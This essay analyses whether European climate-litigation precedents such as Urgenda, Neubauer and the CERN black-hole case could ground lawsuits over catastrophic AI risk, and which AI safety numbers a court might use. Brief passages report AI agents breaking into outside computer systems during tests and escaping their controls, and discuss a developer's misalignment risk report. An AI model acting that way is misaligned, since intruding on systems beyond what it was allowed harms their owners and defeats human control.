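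An AI claimant could use that reasoning. Outsiders know little about what unreleased models can do, largely because developers decide how much access to give. By the Italian case's logic, a government could not excuse inaction by citing a gap in knowledge that it had the power to close. The judges said Italy's first duty was to assess the pollution comprehensively, and then to manage any risks the assessment revealed. For AI, the equivalent would be compulsory testing and reporting, which a judge could require without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

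However, the uncertainty that the court tolerated was about how known poisons affected particular people. Italy did not seem to contest that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health. In the argument over AI catastrophe, people disagree about whether the danger exists at all, and the judgment does not settle whether precaution extends that far. Heri also notes that the court ruled after decades of inaction, whereas an AI claimant would be asking for protection in advance.

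The meaning of "immediate" could also be an obstacle. In Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands did not require the harm to be close in time, but the European Court of Human Rights has since said that an "imminent" risk involves nearness in both space and time. The Italian applicants qualified because they had lived for years in municipalities that the state had listed as affected. Timing might be less of a problem for AI than it was for the climate, since many people who predict an AI catastrophe expect it within a decade or two. Nearness in space is harder to show, because claimants can't point to a specific affected area when a danger threatens everyone equally.

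### Real incidents and disputed forecasts

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. A court could treat these incidents as established facts, since the companies admit them. The incidents also show that software can act in ways its developer did not intend. But neither company reported any deaths, and Article 2 of the Convention requires a risk to life. Article 8, which protects private life, has a lower threshold. Someone whose medical records an agent had copied might be able to rely on it, but the resulting order would concern data security and do little about catastrophic risk.

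An AI catastrophe would be grave enough for any court, but the evidence for the risk is much weaker. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from practically zero to well above 10%. Forecasters base these estimates on judgement rather than measurement, and equally qualified people reject them.

A claimant's strongest case would probably combine the incidents with a limited forecast, such as that an agent able to leave a test environment and enter a company's network might also be able to enter a hospital's. That forecast involves few steps, and engineers can test most of them. A forecast of human extinction involves many more, and the defendant needs to rebut only one. The Convention is therefore more likely to support a claim about, say, an attack on a water supply than one about extinction, even though extinction is the concern of many people who might sue.

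A claimant who proved the risk would still have to prove a breach, because the state may choose how to address the risk. The Netherlands and Germany would also point to the European Union's AI Act, which already regulates the most capable general-purpose models and has the European Commission supervise their developers. The claimant would have to find a serious gap in those rules that a national government has the power to fill.

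Dutch negligence law, the original basis of Urgenda, is even less useful for suing a state over AI risk. In Urgenda, the state conceded most of the points covered by the cellar-hatch test, and it would be unlikely to do so for AI. The district court could also use the climate treaties to decide how much care the state owed. The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires the use of AI to be consistent with human rights, but it does not sort risks into levels, so it would give a judge little help in deciding how much risk is too much.

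Legal scholars have written little about whether the same duty covers AI risk. The most direct treatment, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate the potential existential risk of AI. It combines that right with the precautionary principle, which it regards as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against irreversible harm.

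The Supreme Court of the Netherlands also combined human rights with precaution, so the approach has a precedent. Its weakness is that governments have long disagreed about whether precaution binds them or is merely sensible policy. A judge also cannot use precaution alone to decide which unproven dangers deserve a response, and there are always more of them than a state can address.

Other publications are more introductory. Sancin, a professor of international law in Ljubljana, introduces a collection of studies on AI and the right to life. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat* lists AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to how the two treaties apply to AI, explains that protecting rights may require a state to pass laws, apply them effectively and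 provide adequate resources. A judge would find almost no settled doctrine on AI catastrophe to cite.

### Kalkar and the acceptable remaining risk

German judges have dealt more directly with small chances of enormous harm. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, a type of nuclear power station that uses plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site challenged the reactor's first construction permit. A regional court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria for such reactors into the Atomic Energy Act, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

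The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The judges found this sufficient. They accepted a residual risk, so the authorities could license a reactor even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. But the more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be. The judges did not say how low, and left the executive to decide which risks were acceptable.

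They also preferred an open standard to fixed rules because rigid rules, even if anyone could write them, would hold back both technical development and the protection of fundamental rights. A law that refers to the latest science becomes stricter as knowledge improves, without parliament having to amend it. This argument counts against asking a German court to impose a numerical safety threshold on AI, a field that changes much faster than reactor design did in the 1970s. A claimant could answer that a number need not be rigid if someone has a duty to revise it. Even so, the case supports an order to keep up with the science much better than an order to meet a particular figure.

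Under Kalkar, the constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider a decision if new developments call its basis into question. This is the most helpful part of the ruling for an AI claimant, who could present the agent incidents of 2026 as such developments. Where there is reasonable doubt about whether a danger will materialise, all state bodies must also make every effort to recognise it in time. But the judges left it to the political branches to decide whether a danger has become probable enough to require action.

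A claimant might also try an argument from Kalkar, where the judges held that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens' lives so deeply. Advanced AI may affect them at least as deeply. But a reactor needs a licence, so there was an official act to challenge, whereas a company can normally train an AI model without one. A court would have to hold that parliament must legislate on an activity that is allowed by default, and the government would reply that the AI Act already regulates it.

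### The woman who feared a black hole

A case before the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) came closer to the AI problem. A German woman living in Zurich tried to stop experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. She feared that its new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, as a CERN member state, to press for a limit on collision energy until somebody had disproved the danger by experiment.

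She lost, but the judges began with principles that could help an AI claimant. They repeated that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. Any apocalyptic consequences of a scientific project must be practically impossible according to the state of science and technology. If experts discuss such an outcome, or at least cannot wholly exclude it, and the explanation of how it might happen is comprehensible, the authorities must take suitable precautions. If the state helps create the risk, it must stop doing so, which could matter for a government that funds the training of advanced AI.

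The complaint failed because the woman had not shown that there was any danger to protect her from. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she could not coherently explain how the disaster would happen. The judges set out minimum requirements for such a warning:

- The claimant must explain how the harm could happen, and cannot simply demand that the state disprove it.
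- Isolated warnings are not enough.
- The argument must respond to attempts at refutation and meet a professional standard.
- Supporting assumptions may not contradict the established knowledge of the field. Some of the woman's had never appeared in a scientific publication.
- Other people must be able to check the chain of causes independently.

These requirements apply in full even if the feared disaster is the destruction of the Earth. The judges worried that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a terrible enough consequence. They distinguished the Kalkar case because everyone there agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it.

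AI claimants would start from a much better position than the woman in Zurich. They could point to warnings from many researchers, including some who work for the developers, who have published their arguments for others to criticize. In the CERN case, most physicists considered the disaster scenario refuted, and the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted it. One strong reason to consider it refuted was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing damage. There is no comparable natural evidence that machines more capable than people would be safe. A German court later also rejected the fear of the collider. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that it did so in view of CERN's safety reports, which supported the conclusion that a hazard was impossible according to the state of science. AI developers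 tend to describe the risk of catastrophe as low, which is a weaker assurance than calling it impossible.

The requirement of independent checking would be the hardest to meet. Many catastrophe scenarios depend on abilities that no current model has, so nobody can test them yet. A defendant would call these scenarios hypothetical and argue that they belong to the residual risk every citizen has to bear in a technological society. AI risk falls somewhere between the two German cases. People broadly agree that models can help attackers and that agents sometimes escape their controls, much as everyone agreed about the plutonium, but they disagree about whether either could lead to a disaster on the scale of the one feared at CERN.

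A claimant who met all these requirements would still gain fairly little. The authorities must use the available knowledge and have experts analyse the risk, but if they have done that responsibly, a court will not replace their judgement with its own. Germany had done this for CERN. A government that had never examined the risks of frontier models would be in a weaker position, and the obvious remedy would be an order to examine them. The Strasbourg judges also put the duty to examine the risk first in the Italian waste case.

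### Whether careless AI policy restricts later freedom

The German climate complainants avoided this lenient standard by arguing that weak rules today would lead to harsh restrictions on freedom later. That argument relied on Article 20a of the Basic Law and on a finite carbon budget, and AI has no obvious equivalent of either. Article 20a protects the natural foundations of life, which most AI risks do not threaten. A claimant could object to the electricity that data centres use, but that would be an ordinary climate case.

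The best version of the argument replaces Article 20a with the state's duty to protect life. Suppose the law lets a developer publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the model turns out to be good at helping people create biological weapons. Anyone can copy the file, and no later law can recall the copies. The state must still protect the population, so it has to restrict people instead, perhaps by screening everyone who orders laboratory materials, monitoring the use of powerful computers or ending anonymous access to the internet. A requirement to test models before release would have restricted far fewer people. On this view, permissive rules today threaten freedom much as generous emission limits did, because the release is irreversible and the state will have to respond.

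The best reply begins with the lack of any AI equivalent to a carbon budget: publishing one AI model does not reduce the number of models that the law can permit later. The duty to protect life also leaves the state a wide choice of measures. It could stockpile vaccines, improve computer security or use AI to find and stop attackers, and some of these would hardly restrict anyone. If severe restrictions later are only one of several possibilities, a court cannot treat them as an effect of today's law. But limits on publishing models would restrict researchers and companies immediately.

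This reply defeats the general claim that AI development threatens future freedom. It is weaker against a narrow claim about publishing the weights of a model that has already shown a dangerous ability in tests, particularly if no defence would be ready in time. The freedom argument would be worth making there because it could persuade a German court to review the law more strictly. But the claimant would still have to prove the danger first under the requirements from the CERN case.

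### Who could bring the case

A campaign group would have difficulty suing over AI in Strasbourg. The court let an association of older Swiss women bring a climate case in 2024, but in *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to hear five local associations. The judges reasoned that pollution can harm only people and that the exception for associations rested on considerations specific to climate change. They found no other special considerations in the pollution case, which leaves some room to argue that AI presents them. A group might say that AI also threatens everyone and shifts burdens onto later generations. Heri notes that Judge Krenc, in a separate opinion, argued against treating climate change as exceptional, and that Judge Serghides pointed out that pollution also affects several generations. For now, however, the claimants would have to be individuals. The court turned away some of the Italian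 applicants who lacked sufficient evidence that they or their relatives had lived in the affected area, and an AI claimant would need some comparable personal connection to the danger.

Dutch courts are more open to such groups, since Article 3:305a of the Civil Code let Urgenda rely on the Convention rights of Dutch residents. The Netherlands tightened that article on 1 January 2020, when it also began to allow collective claims for damages. A foundation must now show that it is sufficiently representative of the people it speaks for. It normally needs a supervisory body, enough money and expertise to run the case, and a way for those people to take part in decisions. Its directors may not seek a profit from the case, and it must try to reach an agreement with the defendant before suing.

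The case also needs a close enough connection with the Netherlands. A foundation acting for Dutch residents could easily establish one by showing that most of the people it represents live there. Courts can waive several of the organisational requirements for a claim with an idealistic aim and very little money at stake, as long as the group does not seek damages. A foundation asking only for an order to regulate AI could qualify for this waiver. The stricter rules would therefore probably not have prevented Urgenda from suing, and they need not prevent an AI safety group with a credible base of support from doing so.

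In Germany a campaign group could not bring a constitutional complaint about AI, but an ordinary resident could, because the climate ruling accepted complainants who were in the same position as nearly everyone else. In the CERN case, the complainant had gone through the administrative courts only in urgent proceedings. The Constitutional Court did not make her wait for a full trial, because a ruling would have been useless to her if the world had already been destroyed. Someone who fears an irreversible AI disaster could make the same argument, but would also have to show that the state had taken no protective measures or only plainly inadequate ones, which is difficult while the AI Act is in force.

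Neither climate case established a secure way to sue on behalf of people who do not exist yet. This matters less for AI than for climate. If forecasts of an AI catastrophe within the next decade or two are right, most people now alive would be among the victims and could sue in their own names.

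## How the climate numbers were derived

Both courts used figures produced by outside experts. In Urgenda, the court enforced the lowest value in a range that scientists had set out in 2007 and governments had repeatedly endorsed since. In Neubauer, the court used an official expert council's estimate of Germany's remaining carbon budget, but treated the estimate as a warning rather than a limit.

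### A range from a 2007 report

The Dutch figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research rather than doing its own. Its fourth assessment report, in 2007, compared scenarios in which greenhouse gases level off at different concentrations. The strictest scenarios kept the concentration to 450 parts per million in 2100, which gave a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C. In those scenarios, developed countries had to emit 25% to 40% less in 2020 than in 1990, and 80% to 95% less in 2050. The range already included a judgement about fairness, because it required more of rich countries than of poor ones, in line with the principles of the UN climate convention.

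Governments then took up the range at the annual UN climate conferences, which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands went through in order:

- In Bali in 2007, countries acknowledged the need for deep cuts and referred to the part of the report that contains the range.
- In Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty from 1997, recognised that developed countries as a group would have to make cuts of this size. They urged those countries to raise their targets accordingly, "individually or jointly".
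- In Durban in 2011, they declared the aim of cutting developed countries' combined emissions by "at least" 25% to 40%.
- In Doha in 2012, they called on developed countries to raise their own targets to at least that level.
- In Warsaw, Lima and Paris, from 2013 to 2015, governments repeated the point.

None of these decisions was legally binding, and the countries that agreed the range was necessary promised smaller cuts. The EU committed to a 20% cut and offered 30% only if other countries made comparable efforts, which they did not.

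The Hague Court of Appeal accepted that the conference decisions might not be a directly applicable legal standard, but said they confirmed that preventing dangerous climate change required a cut of at least 25% to 40%. This treats the decisions as evidence, much as a court would treat a party's admission. A government that has said at seven conferences that a target is necessary may find it hard to deny this in court, even if it has refused to be bound by the target.

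### From a range to a legal minimum

The Supreme Court relied on a ruling of the European Court of Human Rights to give the non-binding range legal effect. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, a 2008 case about trade unions, the European court held that judges may interpret the Convention in the light of international instruments that the country has never ratified, if these show "common ground in modern societies". The Dutch judges considered the 25% to 40% range to be such common ground. They also relied on Article 13 of the Convention, the right to an effective remedy. In their view, it obliges a court to look for objective grounds from which to derive a concrete standard, even though the right to life contains no number.

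The state's own record also counted heavily against it. In October 2009, when the Netherlands was still aiming for a 30% cut, the environment minister told parliament that developed countries had not yet offered enough to reach the 25% to 40% cut that was "necessary to stay on a credible track" towards the 2°C goal. After lowering its target to 20%, the government argued that it could reach the same end point by cutting faster later, with planned cuts of 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050.

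The judges did not rule out such a path in principle, but they expected the state to show that it was feasible. The state had derived its 2030 target by drawing a straight line to the one for 2050. When the appeal judges asked what cut that line implied for 2020, the state answered 28%. It never said which measures it would take after 2020 or why they would be enough, only that there "are certainly possibilities". The Supreme Court held that a government departing from an agreed minimum has to justify doing so, and that the state had not. It therefore did not need to find that a 20% cut could never be responsible.

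The state also argued that the range applied to developed countries as a group, so a single country might fairly do less. The judges replied that the climate convention rests on each country's individual responsibility, and that the Netherlands had made no agreement with other countries to divide up the range. A lower figure would also have been odd for a country with some of the highest incomes and emissions per person in the group.

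Another argument was that the IPCC's next report, from 2013 and 2014, had superseded the range. That report gave no figures for 2020 because it focused on later decades. In addition, 87% of its scenarios for meeting the 2°C goal assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air, which no technology could do on the necessary scale. The judges thought it irresponsible to base policy on that assumption.

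A more basic objection is that the 25% target was not law until judges made it so. *The Case Between Urgenda and the State of the Netherlands* (Spijkers, 2020) quotes the Dutch law professor Janneke Gerards, who pointed out that human rights in treaties are "very open and vague". Judges therefore end up deciding what those rights require today. The Supreme Court could not eliminate this problem, but it reduced it by enforcing only the bottom of the range.

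If scientists and governments consider a cut of 25% to 40% necessary, choosing a figure within that range is a political judgment about cost, fairness and caution, but anything below 25% falls outside it. The judges avoided making that judgment by ordering the lowest value. There were good arguments for going higher, since scientists had concluded after 2007 that 1.5°C was a much safer limit than 2°C. Several other figures in the case were also higher, including the state's former target of 30%, the 28% on the state's own planned reduction path, and the 26% to 27% that forecasters expected the EU as a whole to achieve. The later science and these higher figures made 25% easy to defend as an "absolute minimum".

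### The gap between 20% and 25% in tonnes

The Netherlands emitted roughly 220 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 1990, a unit that expresses each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A 20% cut would leave about 176 million tonnes a year in 2020, and a 25% cut about 165 million. The difference is 11 million tonnes a year, about as much as two large coal-fired power stations emit.

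The effect continues after 2020. If emissions fell in a straight line from either starting point to the state's 2030 target, the gap of 11 million tonnes would close gradually, and the weaker path would add about 55 million tonnes over the decade. Meeting the 2030 target would not remove that carbon dioxide from the air. The amount is tiny in global terms, but the judges pointed out that every tonne a country avoids leaves more room in the global carbon budget.

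A percentage cut also depends on its baseline, so revising the baseline upward can bring a government closer to compliance without reducing emissions. The upward revision of the Dutch 1990 figure could improve the forecast for 2020 in this way. Suppose a country emits 170 million tonnes in 2020. That is a 19% cut from 1990 emissions of 210 million tonnes, but a cut of nearly 23% from 220 million.

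### Germany's share of the global carbon budget

The German judges needed to compare the temperature goal in the Climate Change Act with a list of permitted emissions. They could do so because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to an amount that the world can still emit. In a 2018 report, the IPCC put this amount at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) from 2018 onwards for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C.

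The German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU) consists of seven professors whom the government appoints for four years. SRU's *Using the CO2 budget to meet the Paris climate targets* (2020) explains how to turn a global budget into a national one. The council chose a global budget that gave a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C, and allotted Germany 1.1% of it, the country's share of the world's population in 2016. This gave Germany a budget of 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020.

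Anyone can roughly reproduce that figure from the IPCC's global budget for 1.75°C, which was about 800 gigatonnes from 2018, close to halfway between its figures for 1.5°C and 2°C. The calculation works if the sharing starts in 2016, the year after countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

| Step | Gigatonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Global budget from 2018 (1.75°C, 67% chance) | about 800 |
| Plus world emissions in 2016 and 2017 | about 84 |
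| Global budget from 2016 | about 884 |
| Germany's share at 1.1% | about 9.7 |
| Minus German emissions from 2016 to 2019 | about 3 |
| **Left for Germany from 2020** | **about 6.7** |

The Federal Constitutional Court then added up the annual limits in the Act and got about 7 gigatonnes of CO2 equivalent for the years 2020 to 2030. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88% of German greenhouse gas emissions, so the Act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes of CO2. Less than 1 gigatonne of the budget would remain after 2030. The judges expected this remainder to last barely another year, because the Act permitted Germany to emit 45% of its 1990 level in 2030.

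Their rounding favored the legislature. The Act set limits for the energy sector in only three of the eleven years and asked for a steady decline in between. Filling in the missing years with straight lines brings the total to about 7.4 gigatonnes, of which roughly 6.6 would be carbon dioxide, leaving almost nothing in the budget. The limits also left out emissions from land use and from international flights and shipping. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Government advisors say Germany should base climate policy on CO2 budget*, the council calculated that steady cuts within the budget would require Germany to be carbon neutral by 2038, while the Act set the date at 2050.

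### Why the court did not treat 6.7 gigatonnes as exact

The IPCC attached wide margins to its global budgets. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could change them by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Uncertainty about past warming could change them by 250, and future emissions of other greenhouse gases by another 250. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce them by up to 100. Germany's 1.1% share of the 400 gigatonnes is 4.4, so uncertainty about the climate's response alone could lower the German budget from 6.7 gigatonnes to 2.3 or raise it to 11.1.

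The choice of temperature limit matters about as much. The steps in the table give Germany a budget of roughly 2.5 gigatonnes from 2020 for a limit of 1.5°C, and 10.7 for 2°C. Two of the groups of complainants had used about 3.5. The Paris goal of "well below" 2°C does not set an exact limit, and the judges thought that Germany might stay within a budget for a limit between 1.75°C and 2°C. Dividing the budget by population is only one of several possible methods, and the constitution prescribes none of them.

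The federal government considered the council's figure too uncertain to rely on. The court disagreed, for three reasons. The council had used verifiable data and sound methods. The true figure could have been higher or lower, so the uncertainty did not favour the government. And where damage may be irreversible, Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges parliament to take account of reliable warnings even if they are not certain. Parliament therefore had to consider the figure, and the court could use it to support its finding about later freedom. But the judges would not have declared the emission limits unconstitutional even if the limits had exceeded 6.7 gigatonnes.

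The Dutch judges had also faced uncertainty, and they concluded from it that the state should make larger cuts as a precaution, because dangerous climate change might set in before warming reached 2°C. This reasoning was easier for them because they were enforcing the bottom of a range, and a 25% cut was much more likely to be too small than too large. The German figure was a central estimate, so a court that enforced it would have been about as likely to demand too much as too little.

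The German court held that parliament may not choose Germany's fair share arbitrarily, or escape its duty by arguing that nobody can determine the right one, but the court did not say what that share was. SRU (2022) similarly answered critics that countries are already dividing up a common resource, whether or not anybody calculates the shares. This is a good reply to people who want no figure at all, but it does not show that the figure should be based on population.

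*Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* (Buser, 2022) argues that the court could have gone further without choosing a theory of justice. Most methods of sharing the budget take past emissions or wealth into account, and they would give an industrialised country less than its share by population. Two methods would give it more: dividing the budget according to current emissions, which rewards countries for having polluted, and making cuts wherever they are cheapest. Buser considers the first incompatible with the principle of equity in the Paris Agreement, and the second acceptable only if Germany did far more to help poorer countries cut their emissions. A share by population would then be the largest that Germany could lawfully claim, and a court could treat it as a ceiling.

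This resembles the Dutch courts' approach, because the judge rules out the indefensible answers and leaves the rest to politics. It is a convincing way to settle Germany's share, but it doesn't address the 400-gigatonne margin in the global budget. To deal with that margin, Buser proposes shifting the burden of proof, so that the state would have to show a high likelihood of avoiding tipping points, beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly and often irreversibly. That would give the claimants more protection. But with margins this wide, few governments could meet the burden, and judges might end up deciding how fast a country has to cut its emissions.

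Later revisions support the court's caution. *Ist Deutschland auf dem 1,5-Grad-Pfad* (Knopf and Geden 2022) gives a German budget of 6.0 gigatonnes from 2022 for the same temperature limit. Germany had emitted about 1.3 gigatonnes in 2020 and 2021, so the original 6.7 should have shrunk to 5.4. The new figure was higher mainly because the IPCC had updated its global estimates in 2021. A court order to stay within 6.7 gigatonnes would soon have been out of date.

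SRU's *Wo stehen wir beim CO₂-Budget* (2024) reports that Germany has since used up its share of the budget for the stricter limit, 1.5°C. A budget of zero shows that a country has taken more than its share, but it does not help decide how fast the country should now cut emissions. The German government had not accepted the SRU's budget as a guide to policy when Clean Energy Wire reported on an earlier update. The judges may return to the question, since the SRU was invited in July 2025 to comment on four new constitutional complaints.

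### What made the numbers usable

Emissions are unusually easy to put into a court order because they are a single physical quantity. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally whether it comes from a refinery in Rotterdam or a lorry in Bavaria, so officials can add up emissions, divide them among countries and compare them from year to year. Converting other gases into the same unit introduces some error, but the unit has an agreed meaning.

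The quantity also has a known link to the harm. Scientists can estimate how much the world will warm from how much carbon dioxide it will emit, and both governments accepted that warming endangers people. In the German case, this link was too imprecise to set an exact limit, but it was clear that more emissions meant more danger.

The estimates came from the IPCC, a public scientific body, rather than from an expert hired by one side. Its scientists have to agree on an assessment, state how confident they are and report conflicting evidence. Independent experts review the result, and governments then approve the summary, although the scientists decide whether any proposed rewording is correct. A government that took part in this process cannot easily dismiss the findings in court, and neither the Dutch nor the German government really tried.

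Every developed country also reports its emissions under the climate convention, and 1990 had long been the usual year of comparison. The parties in Urgenda could therefore argue about the size of the cut without first disputing how to measure it. The revision of the Dutch figure shows that an imperfect baseline can serve as long as both sides accept it.

The two cases differed most in what governments had agreed. In the Dutch case, they had agreed on a range of percentage cuts for a group of countries by a fixed year, and judges needed only a short further step to apply it to the Netherlands. In the German case, they had agreed on a temperature limit but not on how to share out the emissions. The Paris Agreement deliberately leaves each country to determine its own contribution, and when the Strasbourg court later required states to quantify their limits, it did not supply a formula either.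 Without such an agreement, good science and reliable statistics were not enough to produce a binding figure. Dutch appeal judges found this again in 2024, when they could not find a percentage that would apply to the oil company Shell.

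## Which AI safety numbers a court could use

Urgenda's lawyers could start from a percentage that governments had already called necessary, but an AI claimant has no such figure. Developers, regulators and forecasters do produce plenty of numbers about AI risk, of five main kinds: the yearly probability of a catastrophe, the computing power used to train a model, capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, or a law requires them), how often a model misbehaves, and how well the safeguards around it perform. The law already sets numerical limits on risk in other fields, which would make it easier for a judge to adopt one of these.

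### Numerical risk limits in other industries

The Netherlands limits the danger that a chemical plant or fuel depot may impose on its neighbours. At a home, school or hospital, the risk of death from an accident at the site may not exceed one in a million per year. This risk is calculated for a hypothetical person who stays at one spot outside the site all year, without shelter. The limit was originally in a 2004 decree on hazardous sites. Since 1 January 2024 it has been in the Living Environment Quality Decree, under the country's new Environment and Planning Act. For less vulnerable buildings, authorities may depart from the limit if they give reasons.

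The limit works because the state also prescribes the calculation, including the software and how often to assume that a tank or pipe will fail. Two engineers who assess the same depot should therefore get nearly the same answer. For some common installations, the decree instead gives a safe distance in metres.

Under a comparable goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission uses the goal to guide its rules but did not make it a requirement for individual plants.

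Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if its average probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records. Serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one accident in ten million hours. If a new design has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, dividing that rate equally among them allows each a probability of one in a billion per hour.

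Judges have occasionally named figures themselves. In a 1980 case about benzene, four US Supreme Court justices held that a workplace safety agency must find a significant risk before it regulates a chemical. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. They left the agency to judge risks in the millionfold range between those two figures.

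The Dutch, nuclear and aviation figures all depend on accident records or on the known failure rates of parts. Aviation regulators do not require a failure rate for software that could cause a catastrophe. Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out, but a programming error is either there or not, so the standards prescribe how rigorously a developer must design, review and test the code. This precedent is awkward for a claimant seeking a numerical target for AI, because an AI model is also software, and nobody wrote it line by line.

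### What AI laws put a number on

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers of such models can meet their duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

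| | Whom it covers | What the developer must decide | Number for acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | None |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | None |
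| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework | None |

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity, covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But it describes the likelihood only as a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer could comply after estimating a 1% chance of such an incident, or without estimating the chance at all, as long as it published its method and followed it. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, barred the release of models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This wording uses the language of negligence and leaves whoever decides the case to set the acceptable probability.

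The EU code comes closest to requiring a numerical risk estimate. Its signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, and they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. All three texts also require developers to report serious incidents. A court could use the threshold each developer sets for itself under these texts. California's attorney general can already seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its published framework. This makes the developer's commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to little.

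### The yearly probability of catastrophe

Of the five candidates, the yearly probability of catastrophe is closest to what claimants fear. Researchers often state such estimates in public. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk on that estimate would also be at least 1%, or 10,000 times the Dutch limit for neighbours of a chemical plant.

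The defendant's lawyer could undermine this comparison by asking where the 10% came from. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. The first is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, or about 0.5% a year. In the second, from April 2024, Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50%. Even sincere estimates from one expert can differ by a factor of five, and a defendant could easily find other experts who would say one in a million.

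Nobody has observed enough reactor meltdowns to measure their frequency either, but nuclear engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and critics can challenge each rate. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for an AI catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over a period of months, because AI systems that improve themselves might suddenly become far more capable. Cotra is a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

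Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from a series of claims that break the risk into parts. For each kind of misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer would reject), the company considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past the company's defences. Multiplying the three would give an expected harm, but the report describes its inputs in phrases such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which can't be multiplied. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviewed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the calculation is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The company's claims together implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because it was unsure of them.

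Extending older rules for large accidents to AI would produce a limit that no test could show a developer had met. Dutch planners long used a guideline under which an accident that kills 10 people should happen at a site no more than once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 no more than once in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 no more than once in a billion. Each time the deaths rise tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. At 8 billion deaths, the yearly limit would be about one in 60 billion trillion. A probability of catastrophe could help persuade a judge that a danger is serious, but no one could use it to tell whether the defendant had complied.

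### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of the five to count. For a standard design, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from) and then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. An auditor could check the result against the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran.

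The relationship between compute and danger is much less clear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute limits should alert regulators to models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs. It also recommended that regulators update the limits over time. A fixed limit covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

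The opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the line, has turned out to matter more. According to the research group Epoch AI, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, used 90% to 99% of the total compute when the EU drafted its Act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as having a stronger model generate the training data, and the usual accounting often omits the compute those methods use. A company could try to stay under a limit by moving work to a stage the rule does not count.

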